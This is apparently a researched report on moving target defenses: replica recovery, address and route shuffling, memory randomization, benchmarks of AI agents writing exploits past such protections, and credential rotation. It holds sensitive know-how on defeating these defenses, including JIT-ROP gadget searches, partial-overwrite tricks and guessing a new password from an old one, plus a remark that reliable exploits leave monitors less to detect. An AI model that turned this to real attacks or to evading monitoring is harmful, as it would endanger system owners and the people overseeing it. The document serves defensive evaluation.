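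Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* describes working software based on a related idea. Several machines, called replicas, each hold a copy of the service and process the same requests in the same order. The system tolerates "Byzantine" faults, in which a machine may behave in any way, including sending false messages to the others, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas are faulty. Four replicas can therefore tolerate one faulty machine. A user's computer accepts an answer only when two of the four send the same one, since at least one of those two must be working correctly.

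Without recovery, the limit applies to the system's whole lifetime, so a patient attacker could eventually exceed it by corrupting one replica at a time. Castro and Liskov's system therefore recovers every replica periodically, whether or not it appears faulty. A timer interrupts the replica and hands control to a small recovery program in read-only memory. The replica then checks its copy of the data and gets correct versions of any damaged parts from the others. Replicas also replace the keys that authenticate their messages, for instance every minute, so that an attacker can't use old keys to impersonate a replica after it has recovered. Replicas recover at different times so that the service keeps running.

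This scheme lets any number of replicas fail over the system's lifetime, as long as fewer than a third fail within one "window of vulnerability". Castro and Liskov achieved windows of two to ten minutes with little effect on the service's speed. An attacker could lengthen the window by flooding the network, but the replicas time their recoveries and alert an administrator if one takes too long. Each replica also needs hardware that the attacker can't alter remotely, including a timer, read-only memory and a chip that holds its private key.

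The three-stage example can be used to test the threshold. Suppose a service has four replicas, an independent copy of the attacker works on each one, and a reset at the end of every ten-minute window erases all progress. The service becomes unsafe when two replicas are compromised in the same window.

| Attacker | Chance that one given replica falls in a window | Chance that two or more fall | Average wait |
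|---|---|---|---|
| One hour per stage | 0.07% | 1 in 360,000 | About seven years |
| Six minutes per stage | 23% | 24% | About 43 minutes |

Recovery protects very well against the slow attacker and very little against one ten times faster. The threshold is the same, but the faster attacker violates the assumption that few replicas are compromised at once.

An attacker breaks it more directly by using the same exploit on every machine at once. Replicas that run the same software usually have the same flaws, so their failures are not independent. An agent can write one exploit on its own computer and send it to all four replicas within seconds. If the exploit works, the agent compromises all four in the same window, however short that window is. Adding replicas doesn't help, because the exploit works on those too.

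A defender can reduce this risk by running different software on each replica, as in N-version programming, so that the attacker needs a separate exploit for at least two of the four. In *BASE*, Rodrigues, Castro and Liskov describe a way to make replicated systems cheaper and better at masking software errors, which they say attackers increasingly exploit. Different software adds more protection the longer the attacker needs to develop each further exploit. If an agent can prepare the exploits in advance and launch them together, it can still cross the threshold in a single window.

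Even when the threshold holds, the only guarantee is that the service gives correct answers. Each replica has its own copy of the service's data, so an attacker can steal unencrypted data by breaking into just one.

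## Network experiments with simulated and human attackers

Experiments on test networks show that changing addresses makes scanning less productive, usually with side effects that users would hardly notice. There is much less evidence that it reduces break-ins. Most of the attackers in these experiments were programs that followed a fixed plan, and one test described as a "red team" assessment replayed a recorded attack instead of letting people improvise.

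### How one connection gets through

A network defense can change the addresses of machines, the ports on which services answer, the routes that traffic takes, or the machine on which a service runs. Legitimate users still have to reach the service after each change, and early designs handled this badly. Li (2026), in *LLM*, describes one that periodically gave machines new addresses through the network's ordinary automatic assignment. It could break connections in progress, and it could not change an address more than once every 15 minutes. (Li's title stands for "LSTM look-ahead moving target defense" and has nothing to do with large language models.)

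Newer designs keep each machine's real address and change only the virtual address that other machines use to reach it. They rely on software-defined networking, in which a central program called the controller tells the switches how to handle each kind of packet. Suppose an employee's computer needs to reach a payroll server in a network like the one Li proposes.

The computer first looks up the server by name, as it would on any network. The controller checks that the computer is a legitimate client and answers with a newly generated virtual address, say 10.0.0.87. The computer sends its first packet there. The nearest switch replaces the computer's real address with a virtual one, so anyone reading the traffic further along sees virtual addresses for both the computer and the server. The switch next to the server then replaces 10.0.0.87 with the server's real address and delivers the packet.

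A few seconds later the server's virtual address changes to 10.0.0.142. New visitors who look up the server's name get the new address, but packets sent to the old one may still be on their way. In *Empirical Assessment of Network-based Moving Target Defense Approaches*, a 2016 study from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias briefly kept both the old and new switch rules active so that such packets would arrive. In Li's experiment, one packet was lost because it arrived after an old rule was deleted and before a new one was installed.

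Legitimate machines can keep track of address changes without a central controller. *Final Report for the Network Security Mechanisms Utilizing Network Address Translation* (Michalski, Price and colleagues, 2002) describes a version in which every machine works out the current addresses from a shared secret and the time, so their clocks have to agree. Another version ties each change to the packets themselves and needs no clock.

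An attacker who recorded the address 10.0.0.87 an hour ago now reaches nothing or a different machine. But an attacker who has taken over the employee's computer can get around the defense by looking up the payroll server by name, as the employee would, and receiving its current address.

### Random host mutation

Much of this design goes back to *Random Host Mutation for Moving Target Defense*, by Al-Shaer, Duan and Jafarian. They reasoned that many attacks begin with a scan for addresses and ports, and that a server's address can't be hidden completely because users need it. They therefore proposed changing the address repeatedly, but warned that doing so too often can interrupt services and add delay.

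Evaluations of this method use scanning programs and worms, which spread by themselves from machine to machine, as the attackers. Cho and colleagues list the measures used: the chance that a scan misses a machine's current address, the slowdown of a worm, and two burdens on the defender, the number of spare addresses needed and the size of the rule tables in the switches. According to Li, random host mutation typically needs at least 32 available addresses per machine, so a network of 1,000 machines would need at least 32,000.

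Jafarian and Al-Shaer, writing with Niakanlahiji and colleagues in *Multi-dimensional Host Identity Anonymization for Defeating Skilled Attackers* (2016), later reported that their approach of changing addresses slows naive attackers but is ineffective against skilled human ones. A likely reason is that a server with a new address still runs the same software and answers in the same way, so a skilled attacker can recognize it. They therefore proposed disguising these identifying features as well. They evaluated the proposal analytically and in an exercise where white-hat hackers, who attack systems with the owners' permission, played the attackers.

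### Dodging a scanner in a small network

Li's 2026 study aims to make address changing work where spare addresses are scarce. The test network, emulated on one computer with Mininet, had three switches and eight machines sharing 256 addresses. The attacker already controlled one device inside the network and used the common scanning tool Nmap to look for the others. It could scan addresses in sequence, prefer those near a machine it had just found, pick them at random, or alternate between these methods.

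The measure is the number of hits, meaning probes that reach an address in use. Random address changes alone do little to this number. Suppose the attacker probes each of the 256 addresses once. In a static network, this gives exactly eight hits, one per machine. If the defender reassigns all the addresses at random between probes, each probe has an 8 in 256 chance of a hit, so the average is still eight. Some machines are hit more than once and others not at all, so the attacker finds about five of the eight.

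To reduce the number of hits further, the defender has to predict where the scanner will look next. Li's controller records every probe to an unused address, since legitimate users have no reason to send one. It passes these records to three small LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, a type of neural network that learns patterns in sequences. Each is trained on one style of scanning, and they vote on which addresses the attacker will probably try next. Any machine at one of those addresses then moves to another. Machines also move every ten seconds if no one is scanning. A prediction takes about 1.1 milliseconds, well within the usual gap between an attacker's probes, which Li puts at around 100 milliseconds.

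Li compared this predictive defense with a static network, random host mutation, and FRVM, Sharma and colleagues' network that changes both addresses and ports. Against a scanner that alternated between methods, the predictive defense had the fewest hits over repeated scans, while FRVM's protection faded after a few rounds. Against a purely random scanner, the predictive defense did only about as well as random host mutation, which makes sense because a random scanner leaves no pattern to learn.

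The scanner in this test never reacted to the defense. Li trained the predictor on 24,000 simulated probes for each scanning style and tested it on probes from the same simulation. An attacker who noticed that hosts were being moved away from its probes could scan at random. An attacker could also look machines up by name instead of scanning, and the hit count would not include those lookups.

The attacker's speed also matters. At ten probes a second, a scanner makes 100 probes between two scheduled address changes and would find about three of the eight machines if no addresses changed in the meantime. Each address it finds stays valid for at most ten seconds, which may be enough for a program with an exploit ready to send.

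### Moving services and routes

Ergenç and colleagues studied moving whole services between machines. Their schedules for these moves kept a system under the defender's control for up to 90% of the time. They tested the schedules on randomly generated networks of 20 machines against four kinds of simulated campaign: attacks tailored to one system, movement from machine to machine, ransomware, and "zero-day" attacks of unknown pattern. The attacker started again immediately after every move.

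When the defender had a budget of 12 moves, the attacker held the system about 25% of the time in the ransomware campaigns and 15% to 18% in the others. Ransomware did best because it consists of many short steps, which fit between moves more easily. In longer campaigns of 18 attacks, raising the budget from 12 moves to 16 cut the attacker's time in control from 35% to 20%. With further moves, it leveled off at 10% to 12%. The study has no static network as a baseline, so these figures only compare one budget with another.

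The same study also checked whether a move displaces the attacker. When the defender required each new arrangement to differ from the last by only 10%, a given service or data stream stayed where it was 20% to 25% of the time, and an attacker there kept access. Requiring a 30% difference brought that rate close to zero in small networks. But hardly any of the possible arrangements in those networks differed by that much, so the defender would have had to reuse the same few, which an attacker could learn.

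In *MTD-Playground*, Farhad, Tahera and colleagues (2026) changed routes instead. Their test network has a public web server, an internal application server and a database, which the attacker must pass through in that order to steal data. A controller picks a new route between machines every 10, 20 or 30 seconds. In one scenario the attacker exploits a flaw to run code on the web server, in another the attacker tricks the web server into forwarding requests to the application server, and in a third the attacker logs in with stolen credentials.

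With changes every ten seconds, the reported success rate falls from 100% to 4%, 20% and 16% in these three scenarios. Forwarded requests succeed most often because the web server's trusted connection carries them inside, which spares the attacker one round of scanning. With changes every 30 seconds, the rates are between 54% and 73%.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because, although Farhad and colleagues ran attacks with real traffic, the success rates exactly match a formula in the same paper. If the attacker needs s seconds to scan and exploit a machine and the route changes every T seconds, the formula gives a chance of (T − s)/T that the scan is still valid when the exploit arrives. For two machines in a row, the chance is squared. The table shows the result for the scenario that begins with running code on the web server. The first row applies the same formula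 to a much faster attacker, and the other rows are from the paper.

| Time to scan and exploit one machine | Changes every 10 seconds | Every 20 seconds | Every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 81% | 90% | 93% |
| 5 seconds | 25% | 56% | 69% |
| 8 seconds (the main test) | 4% | 36% | 54% |
| 11 seconds | 0% | 20% | 40% |

The formula assumes that the attacker starts at a random moment. An attacker who needs eight seconds and starts right after a change would finish every time, and could take the two machines in two successive intervals. Farhad and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the schedule, but a sudden change in response times might reveal it. It is also unclear why changing only the route should make a scan expire, since the server keeps its address and its flaws.

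Even taken at face value, the results show only a delay. The estimated time to complete the first scenario rises from 63 seconds to 311, so an attacker who keeps trying would have the data in a little over five minutes.

### What the defender pays

*Operational Cost of Deploying Moving Target Defense Defensive Work Factors*, an earlier Sandia study by Van Leeuwen, Stout and Urias (2015), dealt only with the defender's side. It used the term "defensive work factor" for every burden a moving defense places on its owner, from training staff to delayed packets. The researchers ran traffic between two groups of ten machines for four or eight minutes at a time, with and without address changes.

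Even with changes every ten seconds, UDP traffic kept at least 98% of its normal bandwidth, while TCP traffic lost more than a quarter. TCP, the protocol behind most web pages and file transfers, checks that every packet arrives and slows down when some go missing. UDP sends packets at a steady rate without checking.

| Test | What changed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2015 | Addresses, every 10 seconds | TCP bandwidth down 28% to 29% |
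| Same study | Addresses, every 60 seconds | TCP bandwidth down 3% to 5% |
| Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016 | Addresses | About 30 milliseconds of added delay |
| Li | Addresses, every 10 seconds or sooner | Delay varied up to 8% more; one packet lost; bandwidth down about 3% during scans |
| Farhad and colleagues | Routes, every 10 seconds | Controller's processor use up from 7.6% to 14.9%, memory use from 21% to 37% |
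| Ergenç and colleagues | Services | Number of moves only |

Li attributes the loss of bandwidth to the scanning traffic. The static network in that comparison had no scanner, so the test can't separate the effect of scanning from that of address changes. Li's links also carried only 10 megabits per second, and the 2015 Sandia study found that address changes affect slow networks least.

Farhad and colleagues found no interruptions in ten runs and measured higher throughput with the defense than without it, by up to 31% on one path. They credit shorter routes and faster packet handling by the switches, but a defender could presumably make both improvements without moving anything. Replacing whole machines disrupts service more. Farhad and colleagues cite an earlier system that rebuilds virtual machines and interrupts service for about 11 seconds each time. Service would be interrupted 0.3%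 of the time if each machine were rebuilt hourly, and 18% of the time if it were rebuilt every minute.

Measurements of bandwidth and delay do not show how changing addresses affects other defenses. Many networks have an intrusion detection system, which monitors traffic for suspicious patterns. If a server's address keeps changing, the system may not recognize that the packets are all going to the same server. The 2015 study recommends placing the system where it can read the real addresses. If that is impossible and no one can analyze the effect reliably, the defender should assume that the detection system no longer works.

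Address changes and detection tools can help each other when placed well. In *Dynamic approaches to thwart adversary intelligence gathering*, Kewley, Fink and colleagues (2001) tested changing addresses and ports on an experimental network for DARPA, the US military research agency. One test showed that the changes could disrupt an adversary reading network traffic, and the other showed that they could make detection tools better at noticing an adversary. A defender who knows which addresses are current can spot connections to expired ones, so an attacker who relies on old notes can set off an alarm.

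### The Sandia attack test

In the 2016 Sandia study, Van Leeuwen and colleagues emulated a company network with Windows computers, three internal subnetworks and a connection to a simulated internet. They ran the same complete attack with and without address changes and recorded how far it got at each stage of the "cyber kill chain".

| Stage | Method | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
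| Reconnaissance | Scan and read network traffic | Completed | Thwarted |
| Delivery | Malicious download | Completed | Partially completed |
| Exploitation | Run code on the victim's computer | Completed | Completed |
| Installation | Worm | Completed | Partially thwarted |
| Command and control | Remote access | Completed | Partially thwarted |
| Final objective | Copy data out | Completed | Partially thwarted |

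The defense stopped reconnaissance completely, but the attacker still ran code on a computer inside the network. The attack reached that computer through phishing and a malicious download, which didn't require the scan. If the study had counted only scanner hits, the defense would have appeared completely successful.

"Partially thwarted" means that the defense stops a step if the defender also supplies more information or takes further action. For example, the worm could install itself on the first computer but would not spread, because the controller would detect its unauthorized connections and the defender would cut the computer off. This is the closest result to containment in these experiments, though the changing addresses probably contribute little to it.

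Rules for every possible pair of n machines would number 2n², or two million for a network of 1,000. To keep the rule tables small, the researchers allowed connections only between listed pairs, mostly a workstation and a server, so workstations couldn't connect to each other. Such a list would block scans and worms on a static network too. The comparison network had neither the list nor changing addresses, so the results don't show how much changing the addresses added.

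The test also involved no live attackers, though Van Leeuwen and colleagues call it a red team assessment. Sandia's red team, specialists who attack systems to test them, recreated attacks seen in real incidents, and software then replayed the recorded mouse movements and keystrokes, so the test has no participant count and no times to compare. The researchers chose replay because it makes every run identical and saves the time of highly skilled people. They acknowledge that the scripted attacks were "largely static in nature", that a live attacker would have responded to what happened, and that an attacker who started inside the network might have had markedly different results.

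### Scripts, people and software that adapts

A scripted attacker can make a defense look better than it is. If a saved address stops working, the script fails, whereas a person would look up the name, try another machine or send a phishing email. *COHORT* (2026) describes a system that strengthens networks by replaying attacks on emulated copies of them. It states that its results apply to scripted adversaries, not to those that "observe deployed defenses and re-plan".

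Help Net Security's *Moving target defense must keep cyber attackers guessing* reports that a Sandia team worked with Bharat Bhargava, a computer scientist at Purdue University, to find out how fast an attacker using machine learning could break one of the team's randomizing defenses. The researchers suggest changing the pattern of randomization before the attacker learns it, which helps only if the defender knows roughly how long that learning takes.

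More trials with skilled people, like the 2016 exercise with white-hat hackers, would answer some of these objections, but their results might only partly apply to AI agents. Suppose professional testers took twice as long to break into a network with changing addresses, and a third of them gave up. Part of the delay would come from additional scanning, which software also has to do. Another part might come from confusion, for instance when a tester no longer trusts notes that were right an hour ago. A language-model agent could make similar mistakes with outdated notes. But people also get tired, bored or frustrated, and a program has no comparable reason to stop before its budget runs out. The dropout rate for people would therefore be a poor guide to how often an agent gives up.

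An experiment with human attackers has to record why they stopped as well as when. To predict an agent's behavior, it would be more useful to count the additional steps that each address change forces on a competent attacker. An experimenter could then multiply that count by the time and cost of a step for a person or a program.

### What researchers usually measure

Cho and colleagues found that most evaluations of moving target defenses used simulation, and that fewer used emulation, in which real network software runs on virtual machines. Simulations make it easy to vary the attack, but they can leave out conditions that matter on a real network. Emulated networks are more realistic, but a single computer usually has to run every machine in them, which keeps them small. Li's had eight machines, and Farhad and colleagues' had five.

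The chance of a successful attack was one of the most common measures of effectiveness in 27 papers from 2011 to 2018, but "success" could mean only finding a vulnerable machine. Cho and colleagues found that few of 25 papers that measured costs considered the quality of service for users.

The more recent comparison by Farhad and colleagues covers 15 studies and finds similar gaps. Seven measured how often attacks succeeded, but only four measured how long an attack took, which is the most relevant measure for claims that a defense slows attackers. Nine measured the accuracy of the attacker's scans but defined it differently. Only two modeled attacks with several stages. All 15 discussed the load on the controller, but none reported its processor or memory use. No two studies used the same test setup, so a reader can't tell whether a better result comes from a better defense or an easier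 test.

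## Measured results of memory and software randomization

Randomizing the position of a program's code protects it only while an attacker can neither guess the position nor read it. On the 32-bit computers of 2004, an attacker could guess it in a few minutes. Many later attacks used flaws that leak the contents of memory, and a defender would have to move the code again within about a second to stop them. In 2026 tests, standard memory protections stopped most of the exploits that AI agents wrote, but the most capable models got past them more often than other models did.

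### What address space layout randomization moves

Attackers used to put their own code in a program's input and overwrite an address so that the program jumped to it. Operating systems were then changed to block code from running in memory meant for data, so attackers began redirecting programs to code that was already loaded, such as a library function that runs system commands. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) hides the location of that code by adding a random offset to its address when the program starts.

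Shacham and colleagues studied PaX, an early version of memory randomization for Linux that shifted three areas of memory by separate random offsets. The program's own code and its shared libraries each had 65,536 possible positions (16 random bits), and the stack, where functions keep temporary data, had about 16.8 million (24 bits). A 32-bit address leaves little room to randomize the libraries further. The last 12 bits give a location within a 4,096-byte page, and the system can move only whole pages. PaX kept the first four bits fixed so that programs could still reserve large continuous blocks of memory. Randomizing those four bits would have made guessing only 16 times slower.

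Everything within an area keeps the same relative position, so an attacker who learns the address of one library function can calculate the address of every other function in that library. The offset also stays the same until the program restarts. Linux randomizes the position of its kernel, the core of the operating system, only at startup, so a server that runs for months keeps the same kernel layout throughout.

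*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a study of a processor design that restricts what each memory pointer can reach, classes ASLR as containment because an attacker who has corrupted a pointer still can't predict where to aim it without a separate flaw that leaks information. But ASLR isn't containment under NIST's definition, because it puts no boundary around the resources an attacker can reach. Anyone who obtains the address can use all the code in that area.

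### Guessing on 32-bit systems

To measure how long guessing takes, Shacham and colleagues added a flaw, modeled on a real one, to the Apache web server and attacked it from another computer on the same network. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, while a correct one made it pause, so the attacking program could tell when it had found the library. Over ten trials, the attack took an average of 216 seconds and ranged from 29 to 810. The program made about 150 guesses a second, and an average attack used about 6.4 megabytes of network traffic. They concluded that the only effect of this kind of ASLR on 32-bit computers was to slow the spread of worms slightly.

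On the security mailing list Dailydave, a critic who signed as Brad objected that the test conditions unrealistically favored the attacker, partly because the server allowed 150 simultaneous connections. Shacham and colleagues describe 150 as the default setting but agree that it determined the speed of the attack. If the speed is proportional to this limit, a server that allowed 15 connections would have lasted about 36 minutes on average, which is ten times as long but not enough to stop an attacker who can wait a few hours.

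The move to 64-bit computers made blind guessing impractical, but it did not stop programs from leaking addresses.

### Reading the layout instead of guessing it

Some flaws let an attacker read parts of a program's memory, which often contain addresses. Researchers developed fine-grained randomization, which also shuffles the functions, blocks of code or individual instructions inside each area, so that one leaked address reveals only a small part of the layout.

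Snow, Monrose and colleagues (2013), in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse*, showed how to defeat this defense by using the same leak repeatedly. Their program started from one known code address and read the whole page around it. Code refers to other code, so the page contained the addresses of further pages, which the program read in turn. As it read, it collected gadgets, short instruction sequences that an attacker can chain together to do something the original program was never meant to do. The search ran automatically during the attack, so the attacker didn't need to know the layout in advance.

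A complete attack on Internet Explorer 8 took 22.5 seconds. Against Internet Explorer 10, using flaws that the researchers had put into a plug-in, it took 15.4 seconds or 2.3 seconds, depending on how quickly each flaw let the attack read memory. A version run outside a browser on a saved copy of a browser's memory finished in a fraction of a second.

Snow and colleagues couldn't get applications to run after shuffling them with an existing fine-grained tool, so these timings appear to come from unshuffled applications. The attack never relied on knowing their layout, however. In a separate test, they used the tool to shuffle 52 Windows libraries, and their program found slightly more gadgets in the shuffled versions than in the originals, because rearranging instructions can create new gadgets as well as destroy old ones.

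*Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) measured how much four newer tools, which each shuffle a program once, hinder this kind of attack. The table counts only clean gadgets, those without side effects that could disrupt the attack.

| What the tool shuffles | Clean gadgets lost in applications | Measured slowdown | Slowdown its developers reported |
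|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 28% | 10% | 1% |
| Functions and processor registers | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| Blocks of code | 20% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Individual instructions | 80% | 23% | 5% |

Of the four tools, only the one that shuffles individual instructions left most applications without clean gadgets for some basic operations, such as arithmetic. Even then, an attacker could use gadgets with side effects, which make an attack less reliable. With the other three tools, clean gadgets still covered every operation.

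### How often the layout has to change

Reading and searching the code takes time, so a defender could move it again before the attacker finishes. Ahmed and colleagues timed the search in 17 applications, including web servers and browsers, using four definitions of a sufficient set of gadgets. The fastest search took between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the definition, so they concluded that a defender has to re-randomize at shorter intervals. The choice of leaked address affected how long the search took but not what it found.

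Evans and colleagues estimated that the defender has two network round trips when the attacker needs only a single leaked secret. Fine-grained shuffling gives the defender more time because the attacker has to read many pages instead of one address.

Even so, an interval just under 1.5 seconds may be too long. The search spent about 85% of its time analyzing code and 15% reading it. Analyzing the code ten times faster would cut the fastest case from 1.5 seconds to about 0.3. Some attacks also need fewer gadgets. Ahmed and colleagues' general collections had 7 to 11 types, while the attack by Snow and colleagues needed only five or six. Faster hardware shortens the search too, so Ahmed and colleagues suggest defenders repeat the measurement on their own machines.

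An AI agent can spend an hour writing the search program, which then runs in seconds without help from the model, so the agent itself doesn't have to think that fast. If the layout changes too fast for the program, the agent can try to write a faster one, and the defender may then have to change the layout more often.

### What continuous movement costs

In 2004, Shacham and colleagues considered it infeasible to re-randomize a running program written in C. Snow and colleagues cite a later operating system design that slowed down by over 10% when it re-randomized every five seconds and by nearly 50% when it re-randomized every second. They expected the slowdown to make the approach impractical.

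A system called Shuffler has since reduced the overhead. It runs alongside the program it protects and continually rearranges that program's functions. Ahmed and colleagues measured its effect on eight applications and found an average slowdown of 3% when the layout changed every second, 5% at every 100 milliseconds and 12% at every 10 milliseconds. Changing the layout every second would have been fast enough to prevent every search they timed from finishing before the next change. A defender who expected a search to take 0.3 seconds could change the layout every 100 milliseconds instead.

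Few systems of this kind are in general use, and speed is only part of the reason. Ahmed and colleagues tried to obtain six re-randomization tools and could use only Shuffler. Of the other five, two were unavailable, one was ruled out by policy restrictions, and two had problems compiling or running. None of the four tools that shuffle a program once could completely randomize glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Some of these tools also have to recompile the program from source code, which a company often doesn't have for software it has bought.

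Shuffling can also use more memory. Many programs normally share one copy of a library, which works only if its contents are the same for all of them. Shacham and colleagues point out that simply shuffling a library's functions for each program would end this sharing. They also note that randomized programs are harder to debug and support.

A defender can re-randomize whenever the program sends output, instead of on a timer. An address leaked in that output is out of date when it reaches the attacker, however fast the attacker is. But a busy server sends output constantly, so it may re-randomize far more often than necessary.

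### AI exploit writing with protections off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can turn known flaws into working attacks. It used 898 real flaws, all since patched: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to run unauthorized code on the target and retrieve a secret.

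The researchers first ran every task with the protections off, then turned them on and reran only the tasks the agent had solved.

| Model | Solved with protections off, out of 898 | Solved again with protections on | Share solved again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | 0 | 0% |
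| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (1.3%) | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (0.8%) | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.4%) | 0 | 0% |

The protections eliminated 71% of Mythos Preview's successes and all of the successes of the four weakest models. Among the top three models, those with higher scores repeated a larger share of their successes with the protections on, so a defender can't assume that the protections will stop the same percentage of attacks from a stronger model. The study has no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether the protections hinder agents more or less than they hinder skilled people.

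ASLR accounts for only part of the difference. Wang and colleagues turned it on together with other defenses, so the results don't show how much it contributed. Ordinary programs also got stack canaries, secret values that reveal when an attacker has overwritten part of the stack. V8 got a sandbox around its objects, and the kernel tests blocked access to features that expose more of the kernel to attack.

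The reruns probably also make the protections look more effective than they are. The agents had to repeat earlier successes, and some repeat attempts would have failed even without protections. The totals also leave out attacks that used a flaw other than the assigned one. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret this way in 69 more tasks with protections off.

Some agents got past ASLR by overwriting only part of an address already in memory. This kept most of its random bits correct, so the agents had to guess only the few in the part they overwrote. A 64-bit address gives much less protection against this than against guessing a whole address. Other agents found the kernel's position through side channels, indirect leaks such as timing differences.

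In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether an exploit still works after the memory layout changes. Their test, ExploitBench, uses 41 V8 flaws with the V8 sandbox on. To reach the higher scores, an exploit has to work under several random memory layouts, so one that relies on a fixed leaked address fails. Over two versions of the test with three trials each, Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so for any flaw with the same setup.

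An exploit that passes this test finds the layout information it needs each time it runs, so once the agent has developed it, it can handle new layouts without the agent's help. Randomization makes such an exploit harder to develop but adds little difficulty to later attacks.

Cheng and colleagues also describe a flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. A more reliable exploit is likely to cause fewer crashes, which gives a monitor less to detect.

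Agents have more difficulty when they get only the compiled program. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the vulnerable and patched versions of programs without source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 exploited 20 of 100 flaws. With standard hardening turned on, which included building the program so that ASLR can move its main code, the agent still exploited two of those 20. With so few tasks, the underlying success rate could be from about 1% to 32%, so this result doesn't show that hardening worked better here than in ExploitGym.

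Evidence from heavily protected operating systems is mixed. *Aftershock* (2026) reports that agents used memory flaws to gain higher privileges on Android despite kernel address randomization and several other protections found on real devices. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that attacked a hardened Linux kernel but couldn't tell that a known technique was unsuited to the flaw until the technique failed. The agent made progress after a human expert explained how the kernel had arranged its memory. The same paper notes that an AI-written exploit for the FreeBSD operating system faced neither kernel address randomization nor stack canaries, because FreeBSD ships without them by default.

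In ExploitGym, agents lost little except time when an attempt failed. They could have the target reset to a clean state whenever they wanted, so resets helped them by letting them attack again. On a real server, repeated crashes might alert the owner.

The published results don't show whether the protections contain an agent or only slow it down. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours per task with protections off, but they report no six-hour test with protections on. In the unprotected test, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks well past two hours, with no clear leveling off.

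## Evidence on rotating passwords, keys and tokens

Replacing a stolen credential locks a thief out only if the thief can't guess, steal or issue the replacement. Forced password changes often fail because people choose a new password that resembles the old one. Randomly generated machine keys don't have this weakness, but an attacker may find and use an exposed key within minutes, and rotation schedules often run to weeks or months. In March 2026, someone attacked the software project Trivy again after its maintainers had rotated their credentials, because some of the old ones still worked.

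### Four kinds of credential

| Credential | Who or what creates it | Usual lifetime | How a thief can get past a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Usually a person | Months or years | Guess the new one from the old one |
| Long-lived key | A service, at random | Until someone revokes it | Steal the new key from the same place, or create another key before the old one stops working |
| Short-lived token | An issuing service, automatically | Minutes or hours | Steal the next token, or use the current one to create a lasting key |
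| Signing key | The owner of the issuing service | Months or years | Use tokens signed earlier, if any service still trusts the old key |

Programs use long-lived keys to identify themselves to services such as cloud storage, and developers sometimes leave these keys in their code. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers found an Amazon cloud key in Uber's code on GitHub in 2016 and used it to reach private data on 57 million people.

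A short-lived token does the same job but stops working at a set time. The issuing service signs each token with its signing key so other services can verify that it is genuine.

### One token from issue to expiry

Suppose a company's build server, which turns source code into finished programs, has to upload a program to cloud storage. At 9:00 it proves its identity to a service that issues access tokens. The service gives it a signed token that names the server, allows it to read and write one storage folder, and expires at 10:00. At each upload, the storage service checks the token's signature and expiry time, usually without contacting the issuer.

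At 9:20, malware on the build server copies the token. For the next 40 minutes, the thief can use it from another computer unless the storage service also checks where requests come from. The thief can copy everything in the folder or replace the company's program with a malicious version.

If the company notices the theft at 9:30, giving the server a new token doesn't cancel the old one. The thief can keep using the old token for another half hour unless the company withdraws the permissions behind it or has the storage service check a list of revoked tokens.

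After a stolen token expires, the thief still has the copied files. Any malware on the server also remains and can copy the next token. A short token lifetime therefore helps most against a thief who gets a token only once, for example from an old log file.

A single-use token gives an attacker even less opportunity. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a login code sent to a user's phone to expire within ten minutes and to work only once. An attacker cannot log in with a used code, but a fake login page can still pass a fresh code to the real site immediately.

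Token expiry doesn't protect against a thief who has the signing key, because the thief can sign new tokens for any user with any expiry time. The company has to replace the key and make every service stop trusting the old one, which also cancels all genuine tokens signed with it. Keeping the signing key in a hardware security chip prevents an intruder from copying it, but an intruder who controls the issuing server can still use the chip to sign tokens until the company removes the intruder.

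### Guessing the next password from the last

Many organizations make people change their passwords every few months, partly to cut off anyone who has stolen one. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) tested how well this works with old password records from the University of North Carolina, which required a change every three months. The records contained 4 to 15 successive passwords for each of 10,374 closed accounts.

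The university supplied only hashes, which are scrambled versions of the passwords that let a computer check a guess but don't directly reveal them. The researchers first cracked as many as they could with standard tools. For each account with a suitable cracked password, they tried to guess a later password from an earlier one.

The researchers' program made small changes to the old password, such as raising a digit by one, doubling an exclamation mark or moving the numbers to the front. It had 534 such changes and could apply up to three in a row. They trained it on some of the accounts to learn which combinations to try first, then tested it on the others.

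In an offline attack, such as one on a stolen encrypted file, the thief can make unlimited guesses. The program found the later password for 41% of accounts this way, in under three seconds on average. In an online attack, the thief guesses at a login page that may lock the account after a few errors. Using only the 50 most successful changes, the program broke into 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten.

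People who had made small changes before tended to make them again. Among accounts with a history of such changes, the offline success rate rose to 63%.

Strong passwords were not much safer. The offline attack worked on 54% of the accounts in the weakest fifth and 40% of those in the strongest fifth. The lowest rate, 22%, was in the second-weakest fifth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have made the effort to invent one strong password may not want to invent another.

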